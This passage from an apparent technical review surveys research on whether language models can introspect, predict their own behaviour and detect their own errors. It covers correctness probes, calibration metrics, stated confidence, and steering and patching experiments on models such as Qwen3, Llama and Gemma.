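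On factual questions, the probes may mostly be detecting familiarity with the subject. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their accuracy.

### When a model predicts its own behaviour

The first comparisons between self and other used models' answers rather than their hidden states. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked language models about their own hypothetical behaviour. For example, a model might be given the sequence "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and have to give the second letter of the country it would name next. The models had to answer without written reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned one model on about 30,000 such questions about itself and a second model on the same kind of questions about the first, then tested both on new tasks.

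Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8 percent. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 percent. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability cannot explain the advantage. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 training examples, so more data did not close the gap.

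In a second experiment, the researchers changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training contained no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. If the model had relied on a memorised description of itself, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

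Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, first computing the answer it would give (say, "Togo") and then extracting the second letter. This would explain why models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since they could not compute the whole story before replying. The advantage also disappeared when models had to predict whether they would change their answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent.

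Self-simulation may also explain why the own-model advantage is so much clearer here than in the work of Ashuach and colleagues. A model can work out the second letter of its answer just by producing the answer internally. Working out whether the answer is right would also require some sign of the truth, which self-simulation doesn't provide because it only produces the same answer again.

Other behavioural tests give less support to the idea that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning access that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a language model that correctly identified its own sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, but another model could infer the temperature just as accurately from the same prompt and text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Binder and colleagues' result with work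 on grammar, in which models' stated judgements of sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'. It calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

### The dispute over introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even a clear own-model advantage would not establish introspection in the strong sense. They begin with two kinds of experiment that seemed to show models monitoring their internal states.

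In the first, researchers choose a direction in a model's hidden states and label each sentence in a set by whether its hidden state lies high or low along that direction. The model sees several labelled sentences and has to label a new one. Singh and colleagues found that the label can often be predicted from the input alone, so success doesn't show that the model has access to its own activity. For the direction along which the hidden states vary most, a linear probe on the word embeddings, which the model has not yet processed, did about as well as the model. Another direction came from a classifier of ethical and unethical acts, so a model could succeed by judging the acts. When the researchers shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the classifier, they obtained an arbitrary direction, and the models' accuracy fell nearly to that of always giving the more common label.

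In the second kind of experiment, researchers add a vector for a concept, such as "sushi", to the model's hidden states and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B often reported one and seldom raised false alarms. Singh and colleagues also ran trials in which they left the hidden states alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. The models reported injected thoughts in these trials too. When asked to choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no intervention, they could not reliably tell the first two apart, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual.

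Singh and colleagues argue more generally that a language model does everything by computing over its hidden states. When it judges whether a film review is positive, it uses an internal representation of sentiment, and nobody calls this introspection. A task whose correct answer depends on the hidden states may need no other kind of processing, and it looks special only because outsiders cannot see those states. Strong introspection requires a second-order process, which is about another of the system's computations and can fail separately from it. For example, a person can make good decisions but have badly calibrated confidence in them. Privileged access is therefore necessary but not sufficient for introspection, and behaviour alone cannot reveal whether a separate process exists.

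Their formal condition for privileged access requires the input to carry little information about the label while the hidden states carry a lot. This can never literally happen in an unmodified network, because the input determines the hidden states and the hidden states determine the label. The condition, like every comparison in this section, makes sense only for an observer with limited means, such as one who lacks the network's weights.

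The best reply is that we can know what state we are in without knowing its cause. Someone can know she is dizzy without knowing whether an ear infection or a ride on a roundabout caused it. Likewise, a model that confuses an injected thought with a suggestive prompt may detect its state correctly and be wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues concede that some prompts probably produce hidden states much like the injected ones. If so, inspecting those states could not distinguish the two causes.

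The experiment with shuffled labels may also have given the model too few examples to learn from. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state has 4,096 entries, and the model received at most 499 labelled sentences. If the entries were uncorrelated and equally variable, even a linear probe on the hidden states could label only about 61 percent of new sentences correctly after 500 examples. The entries of real hidden states are strongly correlated, so the true limit could be quite different, but a model could fail this test even if it had access to its hidden states.

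A defender can also reject the strong definition of introspection. Some philosophers hold that people know their own minds largely by inference, using the same methods they apply to others. If that counts as introspection in people, then Binder and colleagues' models arguably have a simple form of it. Singh and colleagues accept that this weaker notion exists, but consider it easy to satisfy and different from the introspection meant in bolder claims about language models.

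This reply leaves the weaker claim tenable but doesn't establish the stronger one, which needs evidence of a separate mechanism. Singh and colleagues describe a first step by Macar and colleagues (2026), who found a circuit in Gemma-3-27B that detects anomalies. Adding a learned vector made the model about 75 percent more successful at reporting injected concepts but left the underlying computation largely unchanged. The model's reports can therefore change without much change in detection, a separation that a second-order process should show. But the circuit may respond to anything unusual in the model's processing, whether or not it represents that processing as the model's own.

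## Correctness probes, calibration and stated confidence in language models

A good estimate of whether a language model's answer is right can help users, whether or not it counts as introspection. Most researchers who study such estimates fit correctness probes, which predict whether an answer is right or wrong, instead of regressions that predict the size of the error. They usually report AUROC, which measures ranking, or the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures calibration.

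R² still applies to a yes-or-no target. If a share a of the answers is right, always guessing a has a Brier score (the mean squared gap between probability and outcome) of a(1 − a), so

R² = 1 − (Brier score) / (a(1 − a))

This quantity is also known as the Brier skill score.

### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. It gives each right answer a confidence of 0.96 and each wrong answer 0.92. Every right answer scores above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.94 and half the answers are right. If all the scores fall into one bin, from 0.9 to 1, the ECE is 0.44. The R² is −0.70. A second model also gets 50 right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. Its ECE is 0, its AUROC is 0.5 and its R² is 0.

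The first model is better for a user who can check 50 answers by hand, because it gives its 50 lowest scores to the 50 wrong answers. But its confidence of 0.92 would badly mislead a user who has only one answer and must decide whether to act on it. Some answers marked right or wrong are enough to correct the first model's scores, by replacing 0.96 with 1 and 0.92 with 0. No recalibration could help the second model, because it gives every answer the same score.

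The ECE also depends on the bins. If the first model's answers were split into ten bins with the same number of answers in each, as Kadavath and colleagues did, each bin would contain only right or only wrong answers, and the ECE would be 0.48 instead of 0.44.

### Three sources of confidence

The source of confidence that needs the least extra compute is the probability the model gives to the tokens it writes, because the model already calculates it. The result depends heavily on which tokens the researcher includes. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, averaging over only the exact answer tokens instead of the whole response raised the AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.59 to 0.88 on film reviews, but lowered it from 0.60 to 0.55 on a test of how models resolve pronouns.

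Token probabilities seem to be a poor measure of confidence when a model reasons at length before it answers. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the average probability of the answer tokens for Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. On trivia questions, this measure had an AUROC of 0.636 and an ECE of 0.251. The model got 72.9 percent of these questions right, so its average answer probability must have been around 0.98. The answer has probably already appeared in the model's reasoning, so the model only has to copy it.

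The second source is the confidence a model states when asked. It is available to anyone who can send the model text, but it tends to be too high and to take few distinct values. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that its AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was within 0.002 of 0.5 on all four sets of factual questions, which suggests that the model gave nearly the same number every time. Stated confidence can also be incoherent. When Xi and colleagues added up the confidence Qwen3-14B gave to mutually exclusive answers to the same question, the total averaged 2.29, although it should not exceed 1. They also cite Kumaran (2026), who found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

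The third source, a probe on the hidden states, requires access to those states and a set of answers marked right or wrong. The marked answers also show how often the model is right, which gives the probe an advantage unrelated to the hidden states. A fair comparison therefore uses the same marked answers to recalibrate the other two sources.

### A probe and a stated confidence for the same answers

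Xi and colleagues compared probes with stated confidence in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Such models are usually rewarded in training only for right answers, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. They prompted each model for an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The probe was a logistic regression, the yes-or-no counterpart of ridge regression, on the hidden state at the last token before the answer. They fitted it to answers to about 10,000 TriviaQA questions and used only TriviaQA to choose the layer and penalty. Another language model marked the answers. They then tested the probe on 1,000 new questions from each of four datasets, with ten answers to each question.

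The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The R² values follow from the published Brier scores and accuracies.

| Dataset | Answers right | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | AUROC, probe | R², probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.59 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.913 | 0.50 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.826 | 0.28 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.704 | −0.23 |

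Recalibrating the stated confidence eliminated the probe's large advantage in ECE on TriviaQA. Xi and colleagues used isotonic regression, which adjusts the scores without reversing their order, on marked TriviaQA answers. This lowered the stated confidence's ECE to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.948 against 0.825 for the stated confidence. It also stayed fairly well calibrated on the other three datasets, with an average ECE of about 0.06, compared with 0.274 for the recalibrated confidence.

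The SimpleQA results show why one score is not enough to evaluate a probe. An ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.70 suggest that the probe is moderately useful, but its R² is negative, which means that always predicting the model's actual accuracy of 6.6 percent would have given a better Brier score. In practice, nobody knows the accuracy on new questions beforehand, and always predicting the TriviaQA accuracy would have given a Brier score of 0.50, far worse than the probe's 0.076.

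The probe mainly distinguishes questions that the model can answer from those it can't. When the ten samples for a question included both right and wrong answers, the probe ranked the right ones above the wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.650. Ranking answers by how often they appeared among the samples did about as well, at 0.637. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was therefore hardly better than taking a majority vote.

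### Moving the probe's signal into the stated confidence

Most users cannot run a probe because they have no access to the hidden states, so Xi and colleagues used theirs to train a model to state better confidence. They sampled 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question and replaced the stated confidence in each with the probe's score. One response named York instead of Glasgow as the first European City of Culture in the UK, with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so they changed the 85 to 66, both in the reasoning and after the answer, and left the wrong answer as it was. They discarded responses whose wording no longer suited the new number, then used 10,000 of the rest to train the base version of the same model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and reason.

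The table compares the resulting model's stated confidence with several alternatives for Qwen3-14B. "Other three" is the average over the datasets not used in training.

| Source of the stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other three | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| Original model, recalibrated on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.825 | 0.714 |
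| Training on unchanged responses | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.814 | 0.723 |
| Training on measured success rates | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.913 | 0.815 |
| Training on the probe's scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.928 | 0.783 |
| Training on the probe's average for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.930 | 0.785 |

Training on unchanged responses barely helped, so the improvement came from the new numbers. The total confidence in mutually exclusive answers also fell, from 2.29 to 1.38.

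ConfTuner, an earlier method, uses no probe and trains only the final confidence number, rewarding a low Brier score on answers marked right or wrong. On unfamiliar datasets it ranked answers better than the models trained on the probe's scores and was nearly as well calibrated, although these figures come from a single training run. A model can therefore learn to state useful confidence without a probe of its hidden states. But ConfTuner's final number was less consistent with any confidence given during the reasoning. Among responses that gave both, the two differed by more than 20 points in 28 percent, compared with 0.1 percent after training on the probe's scores.

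Training on success rates worked less well than training on the probe's scores, even though the success rates were more accurate. When estimated from ten samples, they had a typical error of 0.077 against the model's true accuracy on each question, compared with 0.187 for the probe's average. To find out why, Xi and colleagues built two hybrid sets of labels. Training on labels with the probe's ranking and the success rates' values led to an ECE of 0.145 on the unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.233 for labels with the success rates' ranking and the probe's values. The ranking therefore mattered more than the values. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores vary only with things that the hidden states encode, so the trained model can learn the pattern, while success rates also vary in ways that it can only memorise question by question. The trained models did reproduce the probe-ranked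 labels more closely, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

### Reading the whole answer

An ordinary probe uses the hidden state of a single token. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a larger network called Gnosis, which uses the last layer's hidden states for every token of the question and answer. It also uses the attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on each of the others. Gnosis compresses these inputs to a fixed size, so its running time hardly grows with answer length, and outputs a probability that the answer is right. It has about five million trainable parameters, and the language model stays frozen. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on the model's own answers to about 14,000 competition mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, marking the answers automatically.

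Qwen3 1.7B was the smallest model tested. The training data did not include MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Predictor | Mathematics, AUROC | Mathematics, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | TriviaQA, ECE | MMLU-Pro, AUROC | MMLU-Pro, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
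| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In mathematics, the entropy was better calibrated than Gnosis but much worse at ranking answers. A well-calibrated predictor can also have very little predictive power. On MMLU-Pro, Gnosis had an ECE of 0.05 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B, but its Brier skill score was only 0.10.

Ghasemabadi and Niu overstate their results when they describe Gnosis as consistently better than large external judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model which they used as a judge, outperformed Gnosis on Qwen3 1.7B's TriviaQA answers, with an AUROC of 0.90. It also outperformed Gnosis on GPT-OSS-20B's answers in mathematics (0.92 against 0.85) and on MMLU-Pro (0.78 against 0.75).

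The mathematics score may also partly reflect the predictor's ability to recognise hard problems, since the test combined problems from the AMC 12 with harder ones from the AIME and another competition. The predictor could also use the length of the answer, which Xi and colleagues mention as a known sign of uncertainty in reasoning models. The baselines included neither answer length nor the source of the problem.

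Another experiment suggests that much of the signal can also be found in the hidden states of a model that did not write the answer. Ghasemabadi and Niu used the version of Gnosis trained with Qwen3 1.7B to judge answers by larger Qwen models. The models' hidden states differ in size, so Gnosis presumably used the small model's hidden states as that model processed the larger models' answers. On answers from a 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.93 in mathematics, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on that model's own states. The two figures were 0.86 and 0.89 on TriviaQA, and 0.81 and 0.82 on MMLU-Pro.

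### Planted errors and wrong answers

A probe may detect that something is wrong in the text without predicting whether the model's answer will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied this with arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as the right value plus one or times ten, and had the model continue. They used four small Qwen and Llama models, one of which they tested with and without extended reasoning.

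In experiments by Goel and colleagues, a linear probe distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. The same probe's scores were about as good as chance at predicting which planted errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. The models' stated confidence scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and answers with very high confidence were wrong about as often as those with very low confidence. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models represent the error internally but do not report it.

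The near-perfect detection partly reflects the wording of the problems. When the researchers averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt, a probe on the embedding layer, which encodes only the tokens, had an AUROC of about 0.91. The numbers and units in the text therefore reveal most of the planted errors. Wording is only part of the explanation, because probes trained on four kinds of planted error also detected the fifth, with AUROCs above 0.91.

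The probe's inability to predict wrong answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe was trained to detect planted errors. A probe trained on the failures themselves might have found a different signal. There were also few failures for it to predict. The published accuracies for one model are all multiples of 1/86, and the 258 responses per model cover three versions of each problem, so the experiment apparently used 86 problems. The models solved at most 31 percent of the clean versions, and a planted error can spoil only an answer that would have been right, so there were at most 27 failures per model. With 27 failures among 86 cases, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.07, so an observed 0.5 is compatible with a true value of 0.6.

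### Predictions from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a particularly simple probe on the last token of the question. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model answered correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted the second average from the first to obtain a direction w. If μ is the midpoint between the two averages, the score of a hidden state h is

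score = (h − μ)·w / (length of w)

The study measures only ranking, because this score is not a probability. The researchers found the direction with TriviaQA questions and tested it on five other sets of questions. One baseline was a regression, also trained on TriviaQA, that used a separate model's embeddings of the question text. The table gives the range of AUROCs over six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

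| Questions | Probe | Question embeddings | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

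The question embeddings were better than the probe on TriviaQA itself for five of the six models, but the probe was better in 17 of 18 cases on the three other sets of factual questions. The embeddings seem to support rules that work only for trivia, while the hidden states contain something that carries over to other factual questions, possibly familiarity with the subject. For one model, the correct birth years with the highest scores were Darwin's and Einstein's, but a wrong answer for A. A. Milne, ten years off, also scored very high.

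In this study, such probes did well on simple sums such as 5 plus 2 but failed on GSM8K, whose word problems require several steps. Probes trained and tested on GSM8K did reasonably well, so the hidden states contain information about success on these problems, but in a different direction. For Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence predicted success on simple sums better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.835.

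*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports a more pessimistic result. Its probes on the last token of a multiple-choice question often predicted which option Llama 3.1 8B would choose after reasoning. But the revised version still reports that such probes fail to predict whether the choice will be wrong, and attributes this to the model lacking the necessary knowledge.

That explanation seems too strong. A probe does not need the right answer to detect that the model is guessing, and both Moreno Cencerrado's and Lugoloobi's teams predicted success from the prompt alone. Part of the disagreement may come from the method's strict criterion, which accepts a prediction only above a threshold at which the probe was right 90 percent of the time on validation data. A moderately good probe might never reach that threshold. When the hidden state is read also matters. In a separate experiment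 on MMLU, another multiple-choice test, Xi and colleagues used a probe on the hidden state after the reasoning to predict whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.857.

### Transfer between tasks

In 2024, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* reported that probes trained to detect errors in one dataset often failed on others, and concluded that language models have no single, universal representation of truthfulness. Later results suggest that transfer depends on how similar the tasks are and where the probe reads the hidden state.

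Probes trained on simple sums did transfer to the GSM8K problems on which the trivia probes failed. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that these probes detected errors in the steps of written solutions to the problems with up to 85 percent accuracy. Their task was easier because they only had to detect a slip in a calculation that the model was carrying out, whereas a probe on the question has to predict whether the model will set up the whole problem correctly.

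A probe's ranking can also transfer to a new dataset when its calibration does not. Xi and colleagues applied their TriviaQA probe, unchanged, to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Of the Qwen3-14B responses they scored, 94.4 percent were correct. The probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398 and its R² was about −3.5. If its scores were too low throughout, they averaged about 0.55.

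Unlike the probe's scores, the stated confidence on the same responses had a low calibration error but ranked answers poorly. Its ECE was only 0.045, because the model was confident and nearly always right, but its AUROC was 0.638 and its R² was close to 0. Marked mathematics answers could be used to correct the level of the probe's scores, but not to make the stated confidence rank answers much better.

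### Errors that a model repeats

Many methods of detecting errors assume that a model which doesn't know the answer will give different answers when asked again. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that models repeat in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

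They then tested how well several methods separate right answers from each kind of error. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, are typical:

| Method | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.87 | 0.94 |

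Semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings. It fails almost by definition when all the samples for a wrong answer mean the same thing. Their entropy is then zero, and no right answer can have a lower one, so the AUROC on the same samples could not exceed 0.5. The results for the other methods are more informative, since nothing in the definition requires a probe to do worse. The probe remained the best method based on a single model, but its AUROC fell by 0.13.

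Xi and colleagues found a similar weakness on MMLU, where they presented each question with its options in four different orders. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option in all four, its stated confidence averaged 0.89 and the probe's score averaged 0.67, although fewer than 5 percent of its answers to these questions were right. They conclude that the probe does not detect confident misconceptions. Its scores for these answers were far too high, though lower than the average of 0.91 for consistently right ones.

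Tan and colleagues improved detection by running the first model's answer through a second language model and fitting another probe to the second model's hidden states. This works because different models tend to make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

The second model's hidden states were sometimes enough to detect errors without the answering model's. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a probe on its own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the states of Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from another family, reached 0.813, and one on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874. The researchers used validation data to choose how much weight to give each probe. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight for the probe on the answering model's own states was zero.

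## Whether the network uses the error signal

A probe can detect an error even if the network doesn't use the error signal. The weather network, for example, might move its forecast towards the seasonal average when its hidden state indicates a large error. To test this, an experimenter has to change the hidden state and see how the forecast changes.

One way to do this is steering. She picks a direction v, such as the probe's coefficients scaled to length 1, and replaces the hidden state h with

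h′ = h + αv

while the network runs, where α sets the size and sign of the push. If the network uses the signal, pushing towards larger predicted errors should move the forecast towards the seasonal average, and an equally large push in a random direction should not. Without that comparison, she cannot distinguish a specific effect from general damage.

A researcher can also replace the whole hidden state. In activation patching, she copies the state at one layer and token from one run of the network into another. In mean ablation, she replaces the state with its average over many inputs, which removes whatever was specific to the current input. The state is sufficient for a behaviour if copying it restores that behaviour after she has disrupted it, and necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour.

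### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) applied all of these tests to Gemma 3 27B, a model from their employer, Google. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's short answer, a line break and then a request for the model's confidence. A language model computes the hidden state at each token from only that token and the ones before it, so the hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the request.

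The researchers steered the model at the line break after its answer, along a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases. This raised or lowered the confidence the model later stated, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the model states its confidence also worked, but the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. The model therefore seems to form a confidence signal right after answering and retrieve it when asked.

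The researchers swapped states between questions to test whether the state at the line break represented the answer itself instead of the model's confidence in it. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence on a high-confidence one. A state from another high-confidence question had much less effect, although it also came from a different answer. The swapped and steered states stayed within the normal variation between questions, so the effects are unlikely to come from abnormal network states.

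Probes could also decode correctness and confidence from the token after the line break, but steering, patching and ablating that token had no effect. A probe can therefore decode information at a position where the network does not use it.

These experiments show that the model uses a confidence signal, but not that the signal is accurate. The stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.71. The interventions also came after the answer was fixed, so they could change only the stated confidence.

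### Trying to repair wrong reasoning

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* takes on a harder question, whether the signal can improve the answers. Its main model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved competition mathematics problems step by step. A correctness probe on the last token of each solution, fitted on 100 problems, separated wrong solutions from right ones on 200 others with an AUROC of 0.95. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model gave right solutions an average of 4.87 and wrong ones 4.55. These ratings still partly separated right solutions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.67.

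The researchers then tried four ways of using the signal to raise accuracy:

| Attempt | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the probe's direction while the model writes | 53% before, 47–56% after | 60% before, 60–64% after |
| Choosing among 12 solutions by the probe's score | 62%, against 75% for a majority vote | 70%, against 75% for a majority vote |
| Asking the model to revise its solution | 60% before, 57% after | 70% before, 67% after |
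| Copying in hidden states from a right solution | 65% before, 35% after | 33% before, 33% after |

The paper concludes that the signal is diagnostic, not causal, but two of the four attempts do not change the hidden states. One of these, choosing among solutions, tests the probe. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88 percent of the smaller model's problems, so a probe that ranked solutions to the same problem well would have brought accuracy close to that figure. The probe's high AUROC must therefore come largely from differences between problems. The other, asking for a revision, mainly tests the model's ability to revise. Even when the researchers asked for revisions only of solutions they knew were wrong, accuracy rose by just one percentage point.

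The patching results are hard to interpret because a hidden state from another solution also contains that solution's numbers and stage of progress. Averaging the original state with the one from the other solution reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero, while full replacement left it at 35 percent. The average may be unlike any state the network normally produces, so the drop to zero is weak evidence about whether the network uses the error signal.

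The steering may also be faulty. The simplified code in the appendix fits the probe to standardised hidden states, then subtracts its direction from unstandardised ones without converting it. If the experiments did the same, they did not steer along the direction the probe uses. In the patching experiment, which used problems the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, subtracting the direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, which would make the gain two problems.

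Finally, the probe may partly detect unfinished or misformatted solutions rather than bad reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33 percent of the problems, against 62 percent for the 7B model, and its probe had the highest cross-validated AUROC, 0.977. The researchers limited the length of the solutions, so many of the 72B model's failures may have been solutions that were cut off or gave no answer in the required form. A probe could easily recognise these from the last token, but removing the probe's direction would not repair any reasoning.

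### Restoring the ability to detect errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studies the same line break after the answer. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, labeled each answer correct or incorrect, and then answered again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent. It labeled 98 percent of its right answers correct, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones.

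They measured error detection by

d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a Gaussian curve. A model that approves right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. The shares of 98 and 68 percent give about 1.6.

The interventions used 1,000 questions on which d′ was 1.17. Replacing the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages reduced d′ to 0.09. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in layer 30 alone raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74 percent of the loss. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the same method recovered about 70 percent. In Gemma, restoring the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in layer 35 recovered the whole loss. Restoring the hidden state at either of two tokens between the line break and the end of the prompt recovered nothing, although probes could also predict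 the model's verdict from those states.

Ablating the line break in the undamaged Gemma model changed d′ by at most 0.06. But ablating it together with the last token of the answer reduced d′ more than ablating that token alone (to 0.31 rather than 0.82 in layer 27). The two positions seem to hold much of the same information, so the line break is sufficient for error detection but not necessary.

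Restoring a whole hidden state brings back everything in it, possibly including which answer the model gave. The model could then evaluate that answer from scratch instead of using an evaluation it had already computed. The swaps between questions in the study of stated confidence help rule out this explanation, but the evidence on error detection includes no such swaps.

The study's other main finding is that the hidden state at the line break predicts which errors the model can correct. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. A probe on this hidden state predicted which new answers were right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the best single measure of the model's behaviour reached 0.531. For Qwen, the probe reached 0.679. With 856 cases, the standard error is about 0.02, so Gemma's signal is weak but probably real. Kumaran and colleagues decoded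 this signal but did not intervene on it.

The probe might also be detecting familiarity with the question. The researchers controlled for the model's success rate over 20 sampled answers, and the probe still helped predict whether the second answer was right. But their baseline had an AUROC of 0.915 in that analysis, so it must have covered easier cases than the 856 changed answers, such as right answers that the model kept. When they planted wrong answers written by another model, the probe predicted successful corrections with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.86. Gemma had usually answered those questions correctly, so the probe only had to detect whether Gemma could answer the question.

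### Why the two findings are compatible

The studies tested different things:

| | *Hidden Error Awareness* | Kumaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mathematics in several steps | Trivia with short answers |
| Position | Tokens of the written solution | Line break after the answer |
| Starting point | Undamaged model | Model with corrupted answer tokens |
| Outcome | Share of problems solved | Ability to tell right answers from wrong ones |

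A network can detect that its answer is probably wrong without knowing the right one. As the normal equations showed, the size of an error can be predictable even when its sign is not. The network could therefore use the signal to express doubt even though shifting its hidden states along the probe's direction would not improve its forecasts. Errors are easier to correct in trivia, where the model may already have an alternative answer, than in mathematics, where it has to redo the calculation.

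Whether the model was damaged beforehand also matters. Restoring a hidden state in a damaged model moves its performance back towards normal, whereas the mathematics experiments were attempts to raise an undamaged model's performance above normal.

A direct comparison would measure both outcomes in the same model. Researchers could steer the mathematics model along the error direction and see whether its confidence rating changes. They could also steer the trivia model along the direction that predicts successful corrections and count how many second answers are right.

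*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) intervenes on the text instead. The researchers cut off a solution just after a faulty step, added tags stating a confidence of 95, 50 or 10 percent, and let the model continue. According to the paper's full title, models respond to such tags but fail to monitor themselves as they reason. Models may therefore be able to act on doubt stated in the text but rarely state it themselves.

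### Whether confidence comes from the answering process

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked which parts of a network produce the information that a probe reads. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Their probe read the last layer at the end of a question and predicted the share of 32 sampled answers that were correct. The probe resembled Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) but left the model unchanged.

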